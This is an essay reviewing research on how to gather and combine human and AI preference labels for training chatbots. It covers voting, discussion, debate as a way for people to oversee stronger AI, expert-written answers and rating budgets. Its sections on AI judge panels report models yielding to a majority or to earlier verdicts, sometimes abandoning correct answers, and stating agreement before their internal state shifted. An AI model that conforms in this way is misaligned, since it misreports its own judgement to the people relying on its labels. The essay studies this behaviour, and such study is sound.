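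Judges who merely give in to the majority can appear to have learned from discussion. Suppose three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently. They will be unanimous on 37 per cent of questions, and only 7 per cent of those unanimous answers will be wrong. If the outvoted judge always gives in, all three will agree on every question, and their average accuracy will rise from 70 to 78 per cent. But a majority vote would have reached 78 per cent without any discussion, and 22 per cent of the unanimous answers are now wrong. To show that discussion helps, a study therefore has to compare it with a simple vote as well as with the judges' first answers.

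### Crowd workers who had to explain their labels

The retinal specialists who found that they had been applying different rules for macular edema were clearly sharing information. But the researchers used the adjudicated grades as the reference standard, so they had no separate standard for measuring how much accuracy had improved.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, gave crowd workers one task with an answer key and one that is often ambiguous. The workers decided whether a text expressed a particular relation between a person and a place, or whether a text was sarcastic. The procedure had four stages, which began an hour apart:

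1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, gave a confidence level, highlighted evidence and predicted whether other people would agree.
2. The software formed groups of three in which exactly one worker had chosen a different label. Each member explained their choice in a text chat.
3. The groups discussed the text again. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable".
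4. The workers saw one another's final choices and explained why the dispute had or hadn't ended.

Several details of this design discourage yielding to colleagues. The workers used pseudonyms, never had to produce a joint verdict and couldn't see each other's final answers before giving their own. Anyone with few disputes to discuss got extra texts to label, so guessing the popular answer in stage 1 didn't save any work.

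Whether a dispute could be resolved depended on the task, the number of people on each side, their reasons for disagreeing, and how much and how well they discussed it. Schaekermann and colleagues also concluded that discussion can make answers more accurate. They cite an earlier system, MicroTalk, which showed workers a written counterargument and let them reconsider. MicroTalk produced better labels than independent annotation under various budgets, which suggests that exchanging reasons can improve labels more than counting votes can.

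Discussions like these can take up to four hours for ten texts. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, replaced the other workers with a language model that asks Socratic questions. The model asks an annotator to defend a label, challenges the evidence and asks where the boundary between the two labels lies. The team used the same two tasks and compared its results with the data Schaekermann's group had published.

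On the relation task, annotators questioned by the model were 64.79 per cent accurate, compared with 48.86 per cent for the earlier workers who had talked to one another. On the sarcasm task, accuracy didn't differ between the two methods. Confidence rose for 28 per cent of the annotators questioned by the model, but hadn't changed among the earlier workers.

The groups' score of 48.86 per cent, about what guessing would give on a task with two labels, doesn't show that discussion did harm. They discussed only texts that had already divided them, and "irresolvable" can't match an answer key. The comparison also involves different people several years apart, which could account for part of the 16-point gap. Still, an annotator questioned alone has no majority to yield to and hears no facts from colleagues, so having to justify a label may be enough to correct some mistakes. Individual questioning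 also leaves each annotator with their own label, which suits a developer who wants considered judgements without losing the spread of opinion.

### How 507 people judged AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion, voting and discussion in one study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which examined debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, and a judge decided which statement was true.

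The statements covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One pair concerned whether US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s had constrained an existing market or had only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed will probably choose the second statement, which is false. In each condition, about half the judges began with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one.

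The study had 507 human participants, each in one of five conditions. The table gives the percentage who chose the true statement:

| What the judges did | At the start | After the AI's arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single AI adviser, who argued for one statement | 51.25% | 48.75% | |
| Read a debate | 41.30% | 57.61% | |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.56% | 58.43% | |
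| Read a debate, then talked in a group | 51.97% | 62.99% | 62.20% |
| Read a debate, then talked with two AI models | 50.48% | 54.29% | 57.14% |

Reading a debate helped the judges, but a single adviser didn't. Only the 16-point rise in the second row is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). The judges in that row started well below the others, so part of their rise may be recovery from an unlucky start. The judges in the fourth row gained 11 points from the debate alone, which makes the effect more believable.

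Group discussion did not improve accuracy. Of the 127 people, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 afterwards. They talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. They had already read the arguments for both sides, so they probably had few new facts to share. Three psychiatrists who have each noticed something different about a reply would have more to tell one another.

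Voting produced the highest accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' existing answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.06 per cent before the debate to 62.50 per cent after it. When they gave confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.83 to 65.28 per cent. Both gains are 19.4 points, so weighting by confidence made the vote slightly more accurate but didn't increase the benefit of the debate.

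These figures are for group verdicts and those in the table are for individuals, so they don't show that voting beats discussion by the same margin. Across the second and fourth rows, the share of judges who were right rose from about 47 to 61 per cent. If the judges made their mistakes independently, the accuracy of a majority vote among three of them would have risen from about 46 to 66 per cent. The large gain from voting is therefore roughly what we would expect from independent votes once the debate had improved individual judgements.

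After the debate, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for all judges, so deferring to a confident person would have helped on these questions. It might not help among psychiatrists, who can be equally confident in incompatible principles.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of the models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so a debate could add little new information but could still contain a persuasive case for the false statement.

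To study disagreement, the researchers instructed AI judges to start from either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two with one belief and one with the other. Each debate went to one panel where most judges started with the true belief and one where most started with the false belief, so average accuracy starts near 50 per cent.

When the panel had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered its accuracy from 48.96 to 44.04 per cent (p = 0.022). Without that requirement, accuracy hardly changed, moving from 51.09 to 50.00 per cent. Majority voting without discussion ended at 53.79 per cent.

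Requiring consensus reduced accuracy mainly in panels where most judges held the true belief, from 92.55 to 81.91 per cent. Since the two kinds of panel were equally common, accuracy in panels with a false majority must have risen only from about 5 to 6 per cent. A lone mistaken judge apparently persuaded two correct colleagues in some panels, but a lone correct judge almost never persuaded two mistaken ones.

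When consensus was not required, average accuracy stayed flat because one group's losses roughly offset the other's gains. During discussion, accuracy fell from 97.1 to 84.7 per cent among judges with the true belief and rose from 3.9 to 15.3 per cent among those with the false belief, so the panel became less divided without becoming more accurate.

Much of this movement was yielding. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for those in the majority. With required consensus, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. If yielding were the whole story, minority judges would give up right and wrong answers equally often, but they didn't:

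| Panel, without required consensus | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels whose judges were all the same model, minority judges abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, even though those with the right answer were slightly more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive in these panels, but the effect was not statistically significant in an analysis of the three-judge panels that controlled for confidence (p = 0.22).

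Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels with seven judges from 58.26 to 64.29 per cent (p = 0.006). The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the gain could have come from either the mix of models or the mix of personas. The mix of models is the more likely cause, because in the tutoring study by He and colleagues, changing the model affected labels more than changing the persona did.

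The induced beliefs make these results somewhat artificial. The researchers told each judge to argue from its assigned belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a judge that changed its answer may have been following the second instruction. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them.

### AI discussions as training data

A developer could have AI panels discuss thousands of pairs for less than it costs to bring three psychiatrists together once, but would need to decide how each discussion ends. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three rules that end the discussion once more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents agree. Only agreement among all the agents counts as a consensus in the sense used here. Each discussion was between three copies of Llama 3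 8B, a small model from 2024.

The agreement rules scored 2.8 points higher on average on knowledge tests, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tests. Voting's advantage comes almost entirely from two of the three reasoning tests. On murder mysteries, voting scored 54.8 per cent and the agreement rules 28.4 per cent, but on multi-step questions from StrategyQA, voting scored 58.6 per cent and the agreement rules 58.4 per cent.

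Kaesberg and colleagues think that consensus helps on knowledge tasks because several agents check each statement, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open until the end. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Carro and colleagues, where requiring consensus did most of its harm in panels whose majority started with a true belief. It might matter that every panel in the Carro study included at least one judge instructed to start from a false belief, while Kaesberg's Llama agents had no assigned belief to defend.

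Adding rounds of discussion before the vote slightly reduced accuracy on StrategyQA, while adding agents slightly improved it. Having every agent draft an answer before seeing the others' improved results by up to 3.3 per cent, and a method that limited communication between agents improved them by up to 7.4 per cent. Private votes before a discussion may therefore improve the outcome as well as preserve a record of the original split.

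*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI discussions to train a single judge. Three models evaluated each pair of responses separately. If they disagreed, they discussed the pair, and if they still disagreed, another model read the discussion and gave the verdict.

In one example, a user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours. Both responses answer 16 hours. One judge prefers the clearer explanation, another calls it a tie because both responses are wrong (the shirts dry at the same time), and the third calls it a tie because both seem equally good. The discussion reveals the mistake, which two of the judges had missed, and the final verdict is a tie. A vote would also have produced a tie, but one of the two judges voting for it would have done so without noticing the mistake.

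The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write all the speakers' parts in a discussion of this kind before giving its verdict. Reinforcement learning rewarded changes of mind that led to the right verdict. One part of the reward gave its heaviest penalty to discussions that turned a correct initial majority into a wrong verdict, so the designers evidently expected discussion to spread some errors.

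The resulting judge scored 74.45 per cent on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 67.08 per cent for the best of the other models tested. It also takes much less computation to run than a panel. However, one model writes every speaker's part, so agreement among three speakers does not represent three independent opinions.

For JudgePanel, Qian and colleagues began with 20,000 pairs that already had human labels and kept only the discussions whose verdict matched the label, about 8,500 (43 per cent). They describe the rejected verdicts as incorrect, but a human vote between two chatbot responses is often a matter of preference. If a user had chosen reply A and the panel had made a good case for B, the training set would omit that discussion. The model learns to reach existing labels through discussion. JudgePanel therefore provides no new labels for disputed questions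 and can't show whether discussion would have improved the existing ones.

### Unanimous wrong answers

A developer who does want new labels might accept an AI panel's verdict whenever all its members agree. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often such unanimous verdicts were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 ten-option exam questions and then discussed them for three more rounds.

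The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. On 469 of these, or 23.9 per cent, they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The share was highest in law, at 34.8 per cent, and lowest in mathematics, at 12.1 per cent. On some of the 469, the models may all have been wrong to begin with, in which case none of them gave up a correct answer during the discussion.

Discussion led to the right answer much more often. The published totals imply that the models unanimously agreed on the right answer for at least 1,356 of the disputed questions, nearly three times as many as they unanimously got wrong. But agreement that followed a dispute was far less reliable than agreement that existed from the start:

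| How the models began | Questions | Ended unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In agreement | 2,195 | 117 (5.3%) |
| In disagreement | 1,963 | 469 (23.9%) |

Disputed questions are harder, which probably explains much of the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer who records only the final verdict can't tell a label with a 5 per cent risk of error from one with a 24 per cent risk. Saving the models' first answers too would take almost no extra effort.

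Wang and colleagues propose a check that uses the models' stated probabilities. Each model assigns a probability to every option, and the system averages each option's probabilities across the models. It then lists every option whose average passes a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using questions with known answers, so that the list contains the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. If the list has only one option, the system accepts it, but if there are several, a person decides.

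At the end of the discussion, the check flagged 81.9 per cent of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9 per cent of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule, which sent every question to a person unless the top option averaged at least 95 per cent, did almost as well, flagging 79.4 per cent of the wrong answers and 26.8 per cent of the right ones. The list also shows the reviewer which alternatives remain plausible, but this helps little when there are only two replies to choose from.

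### Questions without an answer key

All these measures of accuracy depend on an answer key, even if JudgePanel's is only a record of people's votes. When a question has a right answer, the facts favour it, so people who pool what they know should tend to move towards it. A dispute about whether a chatbot must always disclose that it is an AI may have no right answer. The psychiatrists could share every relevant fact and still disagree, and agreement alone wouldn't show that their judgments had improved. The check proposed by Wang and colleagues can't be used here because there are no known answers for setting its threshold.

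Discussion can also remove minority views that are worth keeping. The dataset loses nothing of value when a judge gives up a wrong answer to an exam question, but when a psychiatrist gives up a defensible principle because she is outnumbered, it loses a view that some of her colleagues and patients may share.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, studied AI discussions of this kind of question. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault, and chose the 1,000 posts that had most divided the commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed each post in pairs for up to four rounds. The models could blame the writer, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

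When GPT-4.1 and Gemini answered at the same time, they disagreed at first on 464 posts and later reached agreement on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only six posts, while Gemini changed its on 412, so at least 284 of the 290 agreements must have been on GPT-4.1's original verdict. About 85 per cent of GPT-4.1's first verdicts cleared the writer of blame, compared with about half of Gemini's. A developer who used these agreements as deliberated labels would mostly be collecting GPT-4.1's first verdicts.

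How firmly the models held to their own verdicts also depended on the procedure. When they answered in turn and could see earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed strongly to them, while Claude conformed less. Changing the order of the models could therefore change the label without any new fact or argument.

Simply letting a conversation continue can also produce agreement. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, had two copies of a model discuss subjective choices for ten rounds, starting from opposite sides. Averaged over many conversations, the share of pairs in agreement after t rounds roughly followed a simple formula:

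p(t) = [b / (a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

Here b is the chance that a pair in disagreement will agree in the next round, and a is the chance that a pair in agreement will split again. The formula's predictions were off by 7 points on average, compared with 12 points for a constant rate of agreement. If b were 15 per cent and a were 5 per cent, half the pairs would agree after five rounds and two-thirds after ten. The developer would get more unanimous labels just by allowing more rounds.

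Simhi and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate agreement from the models' internal activations. When a model changed sides, it stated its agreement before this internal measure had fully shifted. The measure varies too much within a single conversation to show whether a change of mind will last, and the delay doesn't prove that the model was merely going along with its partner. A developer could test for that more directly by removing the discussion from the model's context and asking the question again.

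## Do richer signals change the trained model enough to justify their cost?

A discussion that improves the psychiatrists' judgement is worth paying for only if it also improves the chatbot. Suppose the three psychiatrists spend an hour on the sleepless user's message, learn about the notice, change their votes and write reply C. If the developer trains only on "C beat A", the chatbot learns the same thing as it would from one psychiatrist who glanced at both replies and chose C.

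Detailed records can lose information in this way before training starts. MultiPref has four labels for each comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowd workers, and it includes separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* (2025) used one of the four MultiPref labels, drawn at random, for each comparison to imitate ordinary data collection. Bakker and colleagues kept more detail by including each participant's opinion in the input to their reward model. Extra detail doesn't always help, even when it is used in the model. After Lin and colleagues edited models to incorporate experts' stated criteria, the models mostly predicted the experts' scores less well.

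### Five ways to handle the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on different versions of one set of ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to gender-related prompts and rated them from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some bad ones. Raters differed on 85 per cent of responses, although this counts a split between "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement.

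The team then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their new responses from 0 to 1. To compare ways of handling disagreement, they built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used DPO on each. The last column gives the change relative to the same models without fine-tuning, pooled across all seven:

| Training set | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
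|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did (reductions of 0.242 and 0.158). They conclude that majority voting suppresses information in raters' disagreement.

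A rounded average, which is also a single number per response, achieved about 95 per cent of the effect of keeping everything. Most of the 53 per cent therefore comes from replacing one kind of merged label with another. A minority can shift an average, which it often can't do under majority voting, but nobody can recover the minority's view from the average afterwards.

Majority voting may also have done badly because of how the team broke ties. With about three raters and five options, the raters will often all choose different ones, and the team's rule then picks one of their answers at random. If the ratings are 1, 4 and 5, the majority label could be any of the three, while the average rounds to 3. This would explain why majority voting barely beat using a single rater. Three psychiatrists choosing between A and B can't produce such a tie, so the 53 per cent advantage may not carry over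 to ordinary preference labels.

The sets also differed greatly in size. Ali and colleagues used equal numbers of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but they don't describe doing so here. The unanimous set was tiny, which probably explains its poor result. In Donkey, where Yin and Shi compared equal numbers of pairs, the pairs on which both judges agreed did better than one judge's labels.

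The team paid participants about $6,000 in total, or roughly $1.10 each time someone rated a response on all five qualities. Collecting ratings from three people per response instead of one tripled the cost and increased the reduction in toxicity from 0.146 to 0.242. For the same money, the team could have had one person rate each of 5,475 different responses, since it had generated nearly 38,000, but it did not test this option.

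### Rating scales and training methods

Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198, so the five-point scale reduced it by about 22 per cent more than the binary one. Participants used only the five-point scale. The team converted their ratings to the shorter scales and dropped every "neutral" from the binary version, which left less data. The comparison therefore shows what a developer may lose by discarding detail after collecting it, as Anthropic's early work did when it reduced an eight-point scale to a binary signal, but not whether people judge better when they have five options. Still, a five-point rating probably takes hardly any longer to give than a yes or no, so even a small benefit would justify it.

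The training method had a larger effect than either the rating scale or the handling of disagreement. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. Both used the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. That difference of 0.139 is larger than the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and majority voting. GRPO might do better with other settings, but these results suggest that a developer could keep every rating and still lose most of the benefit in training.

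Adding a second quality to the data also made the reduction in toxicity smaller. DPO on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, compared with 0.159 when the team added ratings for emotional awareness. Emotional awareness rose by 0.084 with the added ratings and by 0.068 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Low toxicity and faithful representation

These figures are GPT-4o-mini's toxicity ratings, so they don't show whether the models represent the raters faithfully. A model that refused every request would score close to zero without representing any rater's views. Two human experts checked 50 responses and matched the automatic scores about 85 per cent of the time. This supports using GPT-4o-mini to judge toxicity, but the check didn't test whether the trained model reflects what different raters wanted.

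The demographic groups that saw more emotional awareness in the responses produced models that scored lower on it. Black participants tended to give higher ratings than White participants, but models trained on their ratings scored 0.046 lower. Conservatives also tended to give higher ratings than liberals, and models trained on their ratings scored 0.049 lower. The models may have learned poorly from these groups. Or they may have learned accurately that a plainer response was good enough, and scored lower because GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, applies a different standard.

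The paper reports that Black participants rated emotional awareness 44 per cent higher, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.44, so it describes the odds of a higher rating, not the size of the rating. Participants also disagreed within each group, with alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

A developer could test faithfulness by holding back some raters from each group and checking whether the trained model's preferences predict theirs, including how they split. Members of each group could also rate the model's new responses. Keeping every rating might do better than averaging on either test, even if the resulting models hardly differ in toxicity.

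### A year of expert writing

Experts can also write the answers they want, which gives the model far more to learn from than a vote. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven scholars did this for a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. All had doctorates or were working towards one, and they worked in three teams for about a year. They put questions to three language models at a time and marked each answer "great", "acceptable" or "unacceptable". When at least one answer was unacceptable, they wrote a better one, edited a model's answer or adopted a good one unchanged.

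The work produced 2,782 approved answers and 5,386 preference pairs. The pairs took little extra work because the experts had already marked the bad answers, and the team only had to match them with good ones. Sencar and colleagues then trained three versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The baseline used an existing training mix, the second version added the written answers, and the third added both the answers and the pairs. The written answers were a tiny part of the mix, which had about 2.94 million examples of this kind.

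Three assessors compared the versions on 150 new prompts without knowing which version had written which response, giving about 450 judgements per comparison:

| Comparison | Preferred the former | Preferred the latter | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against written answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against answers plus pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
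| Written answers against answers plus pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The written answers made a large difference, but the contribution of the preference pairs is unclear. Adding the pairs gave a small lead in the direct comparison, which could be chance (p = 0.166), and a slightly lower win rate against the baseline. The study had at most 112 prompts with a clear winner. If the true split among such prompts were about 57 to 43, as the judgements in the bottom row suggest, it would have needed roughly 290 of them for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

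The pairs mainly added examples of what to avoid, because in 91 per cent of them the preferred response was an expert's answer, and the model had already learned to imitate the experts' answers in the previous stage. No version was trained on the pairs without the written answers, so the result doesn't show that preference labels are weak on their own. Since the pairs were a by-product, even a small benefit might have been worth having.

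The three team leaders who assessed the responses had also shaped the framework, written and approved answers, and supplied 50 test prompts each. They didn't know which model had written each response, but they may have recognised a style they had taught. Responses from the model trained on written answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline, and longer responses won more often. Some of the extra length is intended, because the framework asks for context and explanation.

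The three leaders also agreed very little on individual prompts, with a kappa of 0.142 overall and 0.036 in the comparison that isolates the pairs. Each still preferred the version with written answers to the baseline, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure. Its size depends heavily on who wrote the prompts. Assessors preferred that version 80 per cent of the time on one team's prompts and 33 per cent on another's. The study shows that experts can teach a small model to give answers they like. Scholars from outside the project would have to judge whether those answers represent the tradition well.

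Sencar and colleagues dropped a few examples on which reviewers couldn't agree, as a supporter of the single label might. But their framework also required answers to describe where scholars disagree and to distinguish majority from minority positions. A model can learn to describe a disagreement from written answers like these, but not from votes. This may do little for the sleepless user, since someone in distress doesn't need an account of a dispute among psychiatrists.

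### One hundred expert hours

The Islamic ethics project doesn't report how many hours its experts worked, so its benefit per hour is unknown. Annotation times from other studies can still help a developer estimate what it gives up by collecting richer records. Liu and colleagues' annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. Ali's participants typically finished in about ten minutes, including the forms, or at most two minutes per response.

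Assume that an expert needs three minutes to compare two replies, another three to write down a reason, and 17 minutes to discuss a pair with two colleagues. All three times are assumptions, and the last is the least certain. With 100 expert hours, or 6,000 minutes, the developer could buy any one of these:

| What the experts provide | Expert minutes per item (assumed) | Items |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 3 | 2,000 |
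| One label and a written reason | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1,000 |
| Ten separate labels | 10 × 3 = 30 | 200 |
| Three private votes, then a group discussion | 3 × (3 + 17) = 60 | 100 |

How discussion compares with the other designs depends on the assumed times. If groups needed only seven minutes per item, they would cover 200 items, as many as the design with ten labels per item. If they discussed only the items on which their votes differed, for 17 minutes each, and their votes differed on 30% of items, they would cover about 247.

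Suppose, as in the earlier example of majority voting, that each expert independently picks the better reply 70 per cent of the time. About 600 of the 2,000 single labels would then be wrong. If ten experts instead labelled each of 200 items, with ties settled at random, the majority would be right 90 per cent of the time, leaving about 20 mistakes. Discussion would have to raise the accuracy of a three-person majority from 78 to 90 per cent to match ten separate votes, and it would cover half as many items.

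Reducing mistakes per item doesn't necessarily produce a better model. If the mistakes are random, they don't push the reward model in a consistent direction, and 2,000 items with single labels cover ten times as many situations as 200 discussed items. Single labels may then be the best use of the budget. But if the experts all lack the same fact, such as the notice about AI, single labels will repeat the error 2,000 times. A discussion could expose the error if someone taking part knows the fact.

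Ten labels help a developer record a split, but they measure it only roughly. If psychiatrists as a whole were evenly divided over a pair, a random ten would split five to five only 25 per cent of the time. They would split seven to three or more unevenly 34 per cent of the time, and the developer might mistake that split for a clear preference.

### Many items or many raters

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off for evaluation, where the aim is to tell two finished models apart. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes their simulator, which imitates human ratings from real datasets. One of these datasets, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. The team tried thousands of ways to divide a budget, with up to 500 raters per item. They deliberately made one simulated model worse than the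 other so they could see which divisions reliably revealed the difference (The Decoder, *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*).

Reliable results that reflect the range of opinion often needed more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one to five. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the developer balanced the number of items against the number of raters per item. Adding items helped more when the measure was accuracy, meaning agreement with the majority's answer, while adding raters helped more when it was total variation, which compares the full spread of answers.

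Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a reply, and one model predicts 90 to 10 while another predicts 60 to 40. Both predict the majority's answer, so they have the same accuracy. Measured by total variation, the first model's error is 0.3 and the second's is 0. To see this difference, the developer has to know the true split, which takes many raters for that item.

Other studies of evaluation differ on how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a fixed budget can give more reproducible results with as many as 100 responses per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document gave more stable results than two ratings per document on half as many documents. The findings are compatible, because comparing one rating with two can't show what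 would happen with 50.

Real raters also judge many items each, and they bring the same habits to every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for this increases the budget an evaluation needs. On one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset. A developer who has only three psychiatrists can't solve this problem by asking each of them for more labels.

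These numbers shouldn't guide the purchase of training data, because a model can learn from similar items during training that one label was wrong, whereas an evaluation needs trustworthy measurements from a limited set. The closest evidence on training comes from document search. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) kept the number of labels constant and compared labeling one relevant passage for every query with labeling up to four for a quarter of the queries. Spreading the labels over more queries put relevant passages nearer the top of the results. But those labels came from an AI model, and the extra labels marked other relevant passages rather than adding opinions about the same one, so the result is only weak evidence for labeling more items instead of collecting more opinions on each.

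### The missing comparison

To test whether richer signals justify their cost, researchers would have to vary only the form of the signal and hold the experts, prompts, hours and base model constant. None of the studies here does this. Ali and colleagues used members of the public as raters and compared training sets of different sizes, and Sencar and colleagues never tested the preference pairs without the written answers.

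Such an experiment could use the budget above. Researchers would randomly assign psychiatrists to four groups and give each group 100 hours. The first group would supply one label per item, the second a label with reasons, the third ten labels per item, and the fourth the results of discussion. All four groups would follow the same list of prompts in the same random order. Groups supplying richer signals would cover fewer prompts in the time available, and the comparison should reflect that. The researchers would then train the same base model several times on each group's data, so that one lucky training run couldn't decide the result.

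The researchers should train on each form of data with a method that can use it, such as a rubric for the reasons or fine-tuning on replies that a panel wrote together. If they instead turned every record into "A beat B", the groups that wrote reasons or held discussions would look wasteful. In a further run, they could reduce all four sets to plain pairs to separate the value of better labels from the value of the extra detail.

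Psychiatrists who supplied no training data should judge the trained models' replies to new messages, with the length of the replies kept similar. They should also vote on pairs of replies, so that the researchers can check which model best predicts where psychiatrists disagree. Training on single labels might produce better replies on average while training on ten labels predicts disagreement better, and a developer would then have to decide which of the two to pay for. At an assumed $200 an hour, 400 hours of psychiatrists' labelling would cost $80,000, about a sixth of the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes as one of the smaller ones.

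## Whose judgement should the data express?

A developer who spends $80,000 on psychiatrists' labels has decided that psychiatrists should be the judges. The chatbot's users, or the company responsible for it, might have chosen other judges. A vote for one reply over another could mean "this is what the company wants", "this is what will help" or "this is what we, the public, have decided". Each meaning calls for different judges and a different way of handling their disagreements.

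### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates these roles. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to label. The designers can overrule any label they think is wrong, because it is only an estimate of their view. Under the evidence model, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something about the world (whether a dose is dangerous) or about a community (whether its members find a word offensive). Under the authority model, the annotators' decision gives the designers a reason to follow it even if they disagree.

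Nobody gains authority just by taking a labelling job. Coyne suggests that annotators can have authority as a group if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to let them decide.

Coyne derives rules for recruiting annotators and combining their labels, but gives none for discussion. The last two columns of this table extend the same reasoning to discussion and dissent:

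| Role of the label | Whom to recruit | Discussion | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' judgements | With the designers, to learn what they want | Correct it, or fix unclear instructions |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | After private votes, to share facts | Look for a missed fact, and keep what remains as a sign of uncertainty |
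| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | None before the vote, because it would change the views | Keep the whole split, because it is the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Yes, as in a jury, without steering by the designers | Let the decision stand and record the minority's reasons |

Some of the roles that annotators play conflict. For example, a developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the company can't then claim that the rest represent the public. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its annotators' independence but keeps control, so that the annotators seem to be to blame for any harm. Other roles, such as evidence and authority, can go together. A jury's verdict carries weight both because jurors tend to find the truth and because they were chosen at random.

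### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

In 2022 the InstructGPT team listed several groups whose preferences had shaped their model. The first was their contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The second was the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The third was OpenAI's customers, who wrote the prompts. Many of these customers had come from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The team did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

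Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension, partly because the researchers screened applicants for agreement with their own labels. But their instructions called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard, so one contractor might have applied company policy and another her own conscience. Coyne thinks vague instructions like these may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

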